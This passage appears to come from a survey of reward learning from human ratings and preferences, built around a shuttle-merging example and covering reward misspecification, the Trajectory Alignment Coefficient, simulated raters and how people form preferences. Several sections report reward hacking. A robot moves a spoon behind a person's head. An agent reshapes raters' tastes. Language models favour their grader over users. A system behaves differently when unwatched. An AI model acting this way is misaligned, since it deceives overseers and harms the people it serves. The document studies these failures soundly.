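| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot scored even higher by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

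Scoring the reference policy with the learned reward function shows whether the reward function or the training algorithm caused the failure. The learned reward function scored the failing policy higher than the successful reference policy, so the reward function was wrong. If it had scored the reference policy higher, the problem would have been that the training algorithm didn't find better behaviour. A shuttle operator has no true reward to train a reference policy on, but could use recordings of a driver whom passengers like.

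No accuracy figure can rule out this kind of failure by itself. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough test error guarantees a good policy. But it also proves that for any fixed error, there are realistic sets of data for which a reward function with that error can still produce a policy far worse than the best one. This is because training leads the agent into situations that are rare in the data.

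Another check is to train a new policy from scratch on the finished reward function. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) shows that the new policy can fail even when the policy trained alongside the reward function seems to perform well. Earlier versions of the reward function may have steered the original policy away from mistakes that the final version no longer penalises.

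### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

It is also possible to check a reward function before training anything on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which compares how a person and a reward function rank the same trajectories. It requires no true reward. The formula is a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

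TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a passenger with equal weights ranks the four merges B, D, A, C from best to worst. Under the learned weights from the previous example, the order is D, B, A, C.

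| Pair | Passenger prefers | Higher learned reward | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | B | D | No |
| B and A | B | B | Yes |
| B and C | B | B | Yes |
| D and A | D | D | Yes |
| D and C | D | D | Yes |
| A and C | A | A | Yes |

There are no ties, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A reward function that ranked the merges B, D, C, A would also score 0.67, but its only mistake would be the order of two merges that the shuttle would avoid anyway. With that function, the shuttle would choose B, the passenger's favourite, whereas with the learned weights it chooses D. An evaluator should therefore check which pairs are wrong as well as how many.

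The TAC can also cover gambles. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive is worth 10, staying parked is worth 0 and a crash is worth −50. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. Ranking gambles therefore tests the distances between the outcomes' rewards as well as their order.

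Ratings complicate the calculation because they produce many ties. If the passenger rates B good, D neutral and both A and C bad, a reward function with equal weights fits these ratings perfectly. But it ranks A and C differently, so its TAC is 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.91. With many clips divided evenly among three classes, a reward function that never ties two clips can score at most about 0.82. An evaluator can leave out the tied pairs, or compare reward functions only on the same set of ratings.

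The trajectories also need to be varied, and it is unclear how many are enough. In a small grid game, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. In a racing game, however, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the TAC predicted which trained agents would be preferred only once the dataset was large enough. Its main experiments collected at most 40 preferences, probably too few for the TAC to help much. Even a large dataset can't reveal an error in behaviour that nobody has ranked, such as a spoon moving behind someone's head.

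### Tuning eight weights by hand

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the TAC helps people choose reward weights. All 11 participants used reinforcement learning in their work and had a master's degree or doctorate. The task was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated craft must land between two flags. Its reward function is a weighted sum of eight features, and the useful weights differ greatly in size.

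One researcher first chose the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and adjusted the eight weights to match the researcher's choices. After every adjustment, they saw the return their weights gave each clip. Six participants also saw the TAC. The researchers then trained agents on everyone's final weights.

Agents landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time with weights from the TAC group and 20 per cent of the time with weights from the other five participants. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. With only five people, a standard error as large as the 20 per cent average means that agents landed nearly every time with one person's weights and almost never with the other four people's. The difference between the groups was significant at p = 0.042 in a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

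Participants who saw the TAC also reported a 30 per cent lower workload. The group without it could have counted the correctly ordered pairs themselves, so the benefit probably came from having the count done automatically after each change. In an earlier study by the 2025 team, also with 11 people, participants choosing between two ready-made reward functions picked the better one 93 per cent of the time with the TAC and 65 per cent without it. The results are encouraging, but both studies are small.

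The Lunar Lander results also show how much a hand-tuned baseline depends on who tunes it. The researchers used the 148 choices to train a reward function automatically, with a loss that approximates the TAC. Agents trained on it landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, which was significantly better than agents whose rewards were tuned by participants without the TAC, but not significantly better than those whose rewards were tuned with it. Someone who saw only the first comparison could conclude that learning beats hand-tuning. Agents trained with the simulator's default weights, which a designer had also set by hand, succeeded every time.

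### Simulated raters

Most tests of these methods use simulated raters. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tests for preference learning, explains that a program answers instantly and has a known reward function, so researchers can check whether the learner found it. They can't check this with people, whose true reward functions are unknown. A typical simulated rater adds up the simulator's rewards over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. To simulate ratings, Kharyal and colleagues divide the range of possible returns into bands and assign each trajectory the rating class for its band.

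Simulated raters are built with the structure that the method is supposed to discover. Their answers depend only on a clip's total reward, and their standards usually stay fixed. People don't reliably rate this way. They judged the virtual dog by its earlier behaviour, and one unfair minute lowered their rating of a whole game. A test with simulated raters shows whether an algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for people.

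This is a particular problem for fairness, because the programmer has to write a formula for it before the experiment can start. Even if the learner recovers that formula, we still don't know whether the formula describes what people consider fair.

Making the simulated raters less reliable helps only partly. The simulated rater in *PB$^2$* (2025) is inconsistent only when two trajectories are similar, which is more realistic than making mistakes at random. But *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) objects that the errors in *B-Pref* aren't based on human data or research on cognitive biases. This matters because biases, unlike random errors, don't cancel out.

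In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) directly compared simulated raters with people. They taught a two-legged figure to stand, walk and run, using either a program's preferences or the majority choice of 50 people for each pair of clips. The table shows average performance as a share of that achieved by an agent trained on the simulator's reward.

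| Training period | Preferences from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last feedback round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last feedback round | Program | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last feedback round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last feedback round | Program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Agents trained by people and agents trained by the program performed almost equally well until the last round of feedback, after which those trained by the program did better. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to choose once all the clips look close to the target behaviour. Simulated raters may therefore be good enough for developing a method, but they can make its final performance look better than it would be with human raters. People would also find it hard to choose between a well-trained shuttle's merges, since most would differ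 only slightly.

The comparison somewhat favours the program, because the researchers scored the agents with the same reward function that the program used to answer. However, the majority choice of 50 people is probably steadier than one passenger's judgement.

Tests with people are less common than they should be. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviewed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models and purely theoretical papers. Only 22 had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors. Of those 22, 41 per cent included non-experts, and none adequately described its participants' backgrounds. Eighteen reported how many participants they had, and the median was 19.

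### Equal amounts of feedback

A comparison between ratings and preferences is fair only if both methods get the same amount of feedback, but there are several ways to measure the amount. One rating requires a person to watch one clip, while one comparison requires two. White and colleagues' participants gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, which leads to these budgets:

| Held equal | Ratings | Comparisons | Clips watched when rating | Clips watched when comparing |
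|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Clips watched | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Time | 200 | 124 | 200 | 248 |

Kharyal and colleagues give each method the same number of answers. As they point out, a person would then have to watch twice as many trajectories for the preference-based methods. Time is usually the best measure for a shuttle operator, because passengers have limited patience. However, the time per answer depends on the length of the clips and the design of the screen, so researchers should report the number of answers, the number of trajectories watched and the time taken.

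They should also count human answers, not the training examples made from them. In one experiment, the 2026 TAC team converted Kharyal and colleagues' human ratings for the Reacher task into about 9,900 pairwise preferences per person. Each person had given only 100 ratings, which form at most 4,950 different pairs, so the figure apparently counts each pair in both orders.

Some human effort is easy to overlook. In the Lunar Lander study, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the TAC and 50 times without it, after the researcher had already judged 148 pairs. Engineers who use the true reward to choose a method's settings also give the method information it wouldn't have once deployed.

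### Asking new people

The people whose ratings trained the shuttle are poor judges of whether it improved. Suppose they rated D good because their camera view didn't show the car behind. The shuttle would learn to push in smoothly, and the same people, watching from the same camera, would approve. Their approval would show only that the learner had reproduced their judgements, including the mistake. They may also approve because they have got used to the shuttle or want their teaching to have worked. New raters with a full view of the road could reveal the problem.

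When the aim is to satisfy one particular person, only that person can judge whether the learned policy succeeds. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) had ten people teach a robot arm tasks such as stacking dishes, then asked them whether its final behaviour matched what they wanted. A stronger test would use new situations and also show each person a robot that somebody else had taught, without saying which was which. If people liked both equally, personalising the robot would have achieved little.

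Raters shouldn't know which policy they are watching. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences. A passenger who hears that one shuttle is the improved version may therefore judge the same merge differently. The order of the clips should also vary, since a mediocre merge may look good after a terrible one. Habibian and colleagues never told participants which version of the robot they were teaching, and half of the participants started with each version.

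The test should include situations that are missing from the training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game where the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin, and nobody would notice until the coin moved. Similarly, if every merge in the training data took place on the same street, holding back a few clips from that street would not be enough. The evaluators should hold back whole streets, traffic conditions and types of driver.

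Comfort and fairness need separate scales. Merge D is more comfortable than A but no fairer, and a single overall rating could make it look better on both. Passengers can rate comfort, while the drivers in the queue should also rate fairness. Asking several questions about each quality lets researchers check whether people understand it consistently. Habibian and colleagues did this with seven-point scales and left one scale out of their statistical analysis because the answers to its questions didn't agree.

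The analysis should respect the fact that ratings have an order but no fixed distances. Suppose 20 people rate two policies:

| Policy | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 9 | 0 | 11 |

The ranking of two policies by average rating can depend on how the classes are numbered. Suppose all of policy X's ratings are "neutral", while 55% of policy Y's are "good" and 45% are "bad". If "bad", "neutral" and "good" count as 0, 1 and 2, Y has the higher average, 1.1 against 1.0. If "neutral" counts as 1.5 instead, X has the higher average, 1.5 against 1.1. A policy with both more "good" ratings and fewer "bad" ones has the higher average under any numbering that keeps the classes in order. Researchers should report the full counts and use a method designed for ordered classes, such as the ordered logit, with separate boundaries for each rater.

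The number of participants matters more than the number of answers, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Habibian and colleagues report statistics that correspond to about 80 independent answers, but only ten people took part, so their p-values are probably too small.

Suppose each participant compares the new shuttle with a baseline and picks one. If 80 per cent of passengers prefer the new shuttle, a study with 20 participants has about an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. If 65 per cent prefer it, the study needs about 85 participants for the same chance. A study of the size typical in the review would therefore miss many improvements that an operator would care about. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a study doesn't show that the two policies are equally good.

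## Values people cannot state directly

Even a study with hundreds of passengers can only collect the answers they give. A passenger may care how the shuttle treats other drivers but never mention it when an engineer asks what makes a good ride. This omission has at least four possible reasons, and what engineers can learn from a rating depends on which one applies.

### Four reasons a value goes unstated

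Some people recognise a value but cannot put it into words. A passenger may be able to tell a considerate merge from a rude one without knowing what makes them different. Ratings suit this case best because the passenger only has to recognise good behaviour. A learner can find the pattern if the passenger rates similar merges consistently and the learner's features cover whatever the passenger is responding to.

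Others have never considered the case they are rating. Someone who has never seen a shuttle hold up an ambulance probably has no view on how it should merge in front of one. Their rating records a first reaction, which they may revise after seeing more examples. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a participant who realised during a study of driving dilemmas that new factors mattered whenever the original ones were tied. A difference between early and late ratings can reveal this kind of change, but a learning algorithm that assumes a fixed standard will treat the difference as noise.

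Some people form a preference only while answering. They watch a clip of the agent, look at the rating scale and settle on a view they didn't hold before. The rating is sincere, but a different question might have led them to a different view.

Finally, some people would rather not say what they value. A passenger may enjoy arriving early even when it inconveniences other drivers, and not want to admit it. A rating reveals this only if the passenger trusts that nobody will hold it against them. People may also choose their answers based on what they want the machine to learn. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it better norms. Such answers are poor evidence of what a passenger enjoys, but they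 may be good evidence of how the passenger thinks a shuttle should behave.

Any of these people could give a "neutral" rating to a merge that pushes in. Researchers can narrow down the reason by asking again later, rewording the question or making the answers anonymous.

### Preferences formed while answering

Psychologists have studied the third case most closely. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews evidence that people often construct preferences when someone asks for them. Slovic opens with a story about three baseball umpires: the first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Most reward learning assumes that raters are like the first umpire, since it treats a rating as an imperfect report of a value that already exists. Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third umpire better. Lichtenstein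 and Slovic, in a later book also called *The Construction of Preference*, suggest that people build preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones.

Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. The safer one had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The riskier one had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would sell each bet for, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

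The usual explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when they set a price and on the chance of winning when they choose. A later experiment found that only a tenth of such reversals came from circular preferences, where someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The rest came from the difference between choosing and pricing.

Slovic also describes a choice between two road-safety programmes. When people chose directly, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4 per cent would have picked the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they put a number on a trade-off.

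Pairwise preferences might give more weight to a passenger's most important objective than ratings do, but the evidence on ratings is mixed. Slovic groups rating scales with pricing, yet in the early gambling studies, people's ratings of a bet's attractiveness depended mainly on the probabilities, as their choices did. A system such as MAVRL, which fits one reward function to both ratings and pairwise preferences, assumes that both express the same values.

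Not every preference is an invention. Slovic limits the claim to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, and reports that the reversals disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Regular passengers get plenty of repetition, and they feel the result each time. In the simulator study by Beggiato and colleagues, people's discomfort ratings kept much the same order a year later. Passengers have less practice in judging fairness to strangers in a queue, so those ratings probably depend more on the question asked.

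Some constructed preferences also fade. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they made a decision but returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. This is mildly good news for reward learning, because people had a stable preference to return to. A shuttle operator could ask passengers to rate some clips again a week later, then give more weight to the ratings that stay the same.

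### Separating values from errors

Suppose a passenger's preferences are perfectly stable. The learner still has to decide which parts of their behaviour reflect what they value and which parts are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone can't settle this. Their argument has five steps:

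1. A person's behaviour depends on their reward function R and on a planner p, which is the process, biases included, that turns values into actions. Their policy is π = p(R).
2. Watching someone can reveal at most their policy, meaning what they would do in every situation.
3. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly that policy, so every reward function fits the data.
4. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be.
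5. The sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who calls with an excellent hand although her opponent Bob has been betting very confidently. She may be trying to win money, trusting that the odds favour her. Or she may be trying to flatter Bob by letting him win, taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Both explanations predict the same call, but they give her opposite goals. Watching her play other hands can help show which goal she has, but only if we already assume something about how she thinks.

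Step 3 holds because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed policy, so any reward function paired with that planner fits the policy.

An explanation of a person's behaviour combines a reward function, which describes what they want, with a planner, which turns those wants into actions. One explanation is simpler than another if a shorter computer program can describe it. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations are barely longer than that: the person wants nothing and acts out of habit, the person wants exactly what they do at every moment, or the person wants the opposite of what they do and fails every time. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any explanation also gives another that fits the same behaviour and is about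 equally simple.

Step 5 is a conjecture. A sensible explanation has to include a lot of detail about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument also depends on a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. But even if step 5 is false, simplicity can't rule out the mirror image.

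More data doesn't help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows the whole policy. The problem is therefore worse than the ambiguity in the earlier example, where two sets of weights ranked the merges in the same order but a rating of merge D could have distinguished the two sets.

Giving a rating is a kind of behaviour, so the argument applies to ratings too. Suppose a passenger rates pushing in (A) as bad and smooth waiting (B) as good.

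| Explanation | What the passenger values | How the passenger rates |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | B over A | Better merges get higher ratings |
| Reversed | A over B | Better merges get lower ratings |
| Empty | Neither | Presses these buttons out of habit |

All three explanations can predict every rating the passenger will ever give. We accept the sincere one because we know what "good" means and have told the passenger how to use the scale. That knowledge doesn't come from the ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a belief a normative assumption, and conclude that people must share many of them, because we can usually work out what other people want.

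Ratings have an advantage over demonstrations here. The assumption about the word "good" is very safe, and a rater doesn't need any driving skill. But the assumption only establishes which end of the scale is which. In the Space Invaders study by Claure, Candon and colleagues, one unfair minute lowered people's ratings of a whole game. They may believe that a single lapse makes a game unfair, or they may simply have remembered the bad minute more clearly. We can't determine which explanation is right from the ratings. If the first is right, a robot should give up a lot to avoid any lapse, but if the second is right, it should minimise the total amount of unfairness.

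Designers need an assumption about people's errors, and each available one has a weakness. The exponential choice model treats mistakes as random, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that many human biases are systematic. Ghosal and colleagues measured errors on a task with a known reward function, but those measurements help only if people make similar errors on other tasks. A third option is to start with a model of a nearly rational person and adjust it to fit the data. A designer could also replay the ride and ask the passenger whether the rating still stands. People's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order, but a rating they uphold on a second look is better evidence than one they take back.

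### When the model has no term for fairness

The learner also needs a term for each thing the passenger cares about. Suppose the engineers include progress and comfort but forget fairness. The passenger's true weights are 0.3 for progress, 0.1 for comfort and 0.6 for fairness. To make the learner's job as easy as possible, suppose that each rating reveals the exact return. The passenger's returns for A and B are 0.43 and 0.72, so the learner solves

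0.9·w₁ + 0.4·w₂ = 0.43

0.5·w₁ + 0.9·w₂ = 0.72

The solution is a weight of 0.16 on progress and 0.71 on comfort. Comfort therefore gets about four fifths of the learner's total weight, compared with a tenth of the passenger's. Because B is both smoother and fairer than A, the learner has attributed the effect of the passenger's concern for fairness to comfort.

| Merge | Passenger's return | Learner's prediction |
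|---|---|---|
| A: pushes in | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| B: waits smoothly | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| C: brakes hard | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| D: pushes in smoothly | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The model fits both ratings perfectly, and the shuttle behaves well when it can wait smoothly. When only C and D are possible, the shuttle chooses D, although this passenger clearly prefers C. In the earlier updating example, a rating of C could separate comfort from fairness because the learner had a term for each. Here, more ratings of merges like A and B will only make the learner more confident in the wrong weights.

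A rating of C would at least expose a problem. This passenger ranks C above A, but A beats C on both progress and comfort, so no positive weights can produce that ranking. A learner that expects occasional mistakes may treat the rating as one and lower its estimate of the passenger's reliability, β, even though the rating reflects a value. A better response is to consider that the model may be wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) cites earlier robots that check how well any of their candidate reward functions explains a person's input, and flag input that none of them can explain.

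A neural network can learn features that no engineer has named, but it can't learn fairness if its inputs leave out the cars behind. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) instead ask people which of two trajectories they prefer overall and which is better on each named value. They learn a separate reward function for each value, so nobody has to write a formula for fairness. But somebody still has to name fairness as a value, and the method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means.

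### Importance that depends on the situation

A model can also include a feature but give it the wrong weight. Delaying a taxi by five seconds is a small discourtesy, but delaying an ambulance that long is much more serious. If the model has a single fairness weight, the learned value will fall somewhere between the right weights for the two cases.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, studied this problem with a simulated robot arm. Their robot should keep away from a hot stove but can ignore a cold one. They argue that the person's concern for safety hasn't changed, only how much the distance to the stove matters. Their method adjusts each feature to the situation before weighting it:

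R = θ₁·φ′₁ + θ₂·φ′₂ + …

A neural network calculates each calibrated feature φ′ from the original measurement and the state of the surroundings. To train the network, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one the robot better respects that feature. With the stove off, every distance should get the same value. The robot learns the weights θ by asking which situation the person prefers overall.

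Overall preferences alone cannot separate a feature's weight from how much the situation scales that feature. A feature with a weight of 0.5 that the situation scales by 0.4 has the same effect as an unscaled feature with a weight of 0.2. Asking people about single features gives the learner the information it needs to separate the two.

In simulation, the method needed about a tenth as many overall preferences as its rivals to reach the same accuracy. With 5 to 10 of these preferences, it was up to 15 per cent better. These counts exclude the 100 or 300 questions each method asked beforehand. When only one feature depended on the situation, the researchers also let their method ask all 100 questions about that feature, assuming users would know which one it was. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on the situation.

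Twelve people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They judged the calibrated features significantly better than the original ones, with little further improvement after 50 answers per feature. Six people preferred the same general pattern for distance from a person, while the other six had five different patterns between them. The study didn't compare this with another learning method, so it shows that people can teach these relationships but not that this is the best way to do it. The method also requires features that people can understand, so it can correct the importance of fairness but can't detect that fairness is missing.

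### Questions about neglected features

Merker and colleagues start from the fact that people can't attend to everything at once. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but forget about the person sitting beside it. The robot then learns a misleading weight for distance from people.

The robot sorts its features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those that are irrelevant. It keeps its beliefs about the well-taught features, resets its beliefs about the neglected ones so that every weight for them is equally plausible, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. Most of its uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so it asks about them when it chooses questions by expected information gain. It can also tell the person which features to concentrate on.

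In simulation, the new starting beliefs improved the score over standard preference learning by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8 per cent. Telling people where to look had a drawback when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature. Performance peaked early and then declined, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others.

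In a study with 12 people, the starting beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. Participants also found questions with explanations easier to answer, but some disliked the focus on one feature. One was unsure how much to prioritise it over the others, and another preferred to balance the features themselves.

The researchers had told the participants all four objectives beforehand and gave the robot the correct sorting of features. The study therefore shows how to recover a value that someone has stated but taught badly. Unstated values are riskier because a language model uses the task description to identify irrelevant features, and an unstated value is likely to be missing from that description. If the model labels the delay to other drivers as irrelevant, the robot's initial estimate of that feature's weight is close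 to zero, and the robot is unlikely to ask about it.

### Helping people find the words

Another approach is to help people work out what they value and say it. Blair and colleagues built a system that does this through conversation. It shows a person several varied examples of an agent's behaviour and asks them to explain what is right or wrong with each. A language model, GPT-3.5, then guesses which features the person is using and suggests others they might consider. After the person responds, the system asks about the example it finds hardest to classify. The language model then uses the whole conversation to judge whether new behaviour matches the person's values, so the conversation serves as the reward function.

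Blair and colleagues tested this with 30 people in two studies. In one, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples among its neighbours' orchards was behaving "respectfully". In the other, nine decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk in an unavoidable crash. The table shows how well each method predicted a participant's own later judgements. The figures for respect give equal weight to both kinds of answer, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

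| Method | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network for everyone, 30 labels each | 48% | 77% |

Reflection improved the language model's predictions in both studies, although the improvement for driving was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The conversation used only four labelled examples per person for respect and six for driving.

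The conversation used people's time less efficiently than labelling did. The driving conversation took 18 and a half minutes on average. Participants labelled 50 dilemmas in about 12 minutes, so 30 labels would take around seven, and a simple network trained on 30 labels gave much better predictions. For respect, the conversation took about 16 minutes and 30 labels would take about eight, but the conversation gave better predictions. The comparison somewhat favours labelling, because participants labelled after the conversation, which may have made their labels more consistent. A newer language model would probably also do better than GPT-3.5.

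Conversation seems most useful when a word means different things to different people. Participants used 12 features between them to judge respect. One considered only whether the agent stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three others used seven features each. Only two participants used the same set. This fits poorly with Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' assumption that people nearly agree on what a value means.

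Conversation works less well for values that people can recognise but not explain. One participant in the driving study relied on "first instinct" or "vibes" in several difficult cases. Asking people for reasons may produce explanations that don't match their judgements, and asking only for a label avoids that risk. People may also find it easier to press a button than to discuss a preference they would rather not admit.

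### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to get people to answer in the way the learner expects, rather than adapting the learner to people. Some learners assume that people compare the sum of rewards in two clips, and others assume that people compare regret. The researchers used a delivery game to test whether they could make people's answers fit either assumption more closely.

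Researchers tried showing people the summed reward or regret for each clip, teaching them to calculate it, and changing the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which favours judging by summed reward. Others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which favours judging by regret.

| Method | Aimed at summed reward | Aimed at regret |
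|---|---|---|
| Show the figure | Closer fit | Closer fit |
| Train people in the same game | Closer fit | Closer fit |
| Train people, then switch games | Closer fit | No clear change |
| Change the question | Slightly closer fit | No significant change |

The experiment on the displayed figures had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. Participants trained on regret did no better in the new game, probably because the calculation had tired them out. They reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on summed reward.

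In most cases, the changed answers also led to better reward functions. The clear exception was training people to use summed reward in the same game, where their answers fitted the model much better but the learned reward functions performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem with summed reward, in which answers can fit the model very well without determining the reward function.

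Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path would probably lead. The question significantly shifted answers towards the regret model, which was not the one they intended.

The researchers say they want to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. Their experiments can't test whether they succeeded, because they taught everyone the game's reward function beforehand. Passengers, however, have their own sense of comfort. If an operator trains them to rate a ride by adding up its jolts, they may start to care about jolts they had never noticed.

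### Measuring a value or creating it

Both approaches may therefore shape the value they are supposed to measure. The evidence is more direct for the conversational approach. Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions led several participants to revise what they meant by respect. They regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be one. But the same participants then provided the labels used to test the system. If someone adopts a criterion the language model suggested, the model will predict their later judgements better, even if they would never have used that criterion otherwise.

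A neutral method of eliciting these values may not exist. If a passenger has no settled view on letting others merge, the choice of clips and the labels on the scale will also influence the answer. Slovic quotes a recommendation from work on valuing the environment that researchers in this position should act as architects, who help people build a value they can defend, and "not as archaeologists". Slovic also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's warning that doctors who help patients form preferences should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. MacLean offers no simple rules for doing this.

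An operator can at least test how much a method influences people. It could randomly assign passengers to two versions of the conversation that suggest different criteria, then ask everyone to rate the same merges a week later. If the two groups still disagree, the suggestions have had a lasting effect on what people say they value. If they agree, the conversation has probably helped people express something they already cared about. Passengers should also rate some merges before the conversation so researchers can see what changed.

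### Pleasing the rater

Whichever method the operator uses, the shuttle learns from what people say about its behaviour. It can earn a good rating by doing what the passenger cares about or by doing whatever makes the passenger press "good". These differ when the rater misses something, as in the earlier example of passengers whose camera didn't show the car behind.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how an agent that is trying to satisfy human preferences might even gain by changing the rater. Suppose considerate merging is so difficult in one city that the shuttle can score at most 0.6 out of 1 by its passengers' present tastes. It could instead get them used to pushing in, which would score 0.57 by their present tastes but 1 by their new ones. If the shuttle assigns a 10 per cent probability to the new tastes being the right standard, the expected score from influencing passengers is 0.1 ×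 1 + 0.9 × 0.57 = 0.61, slightly more than 0.6. A policy that learns from live ratings over many months might gain from this, but one trained on a fixed, stored reward function would not.

Ordinary ratings can't show whether a designer has trained an agent to please the rater or to serve the person, because both kinds of agent behave identically whenever the two goals require the same action. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) presents a way to tell these agents apart in language models. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

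A shuttle is much simpler than o3 and may have nothing like a belief about who is grading it. But if its sensors detect whether anyone is on board, it can still learn to behave differently when nobody is rating it. An operator can check by comparing its merges with and without passengers. Harder braking in an empty shuttle may be harmless, since nobody is inside to feel it. But if the empty shuttle starts pushing into queues, the drivers behind lose as much time as they would if it were carrying passengers.
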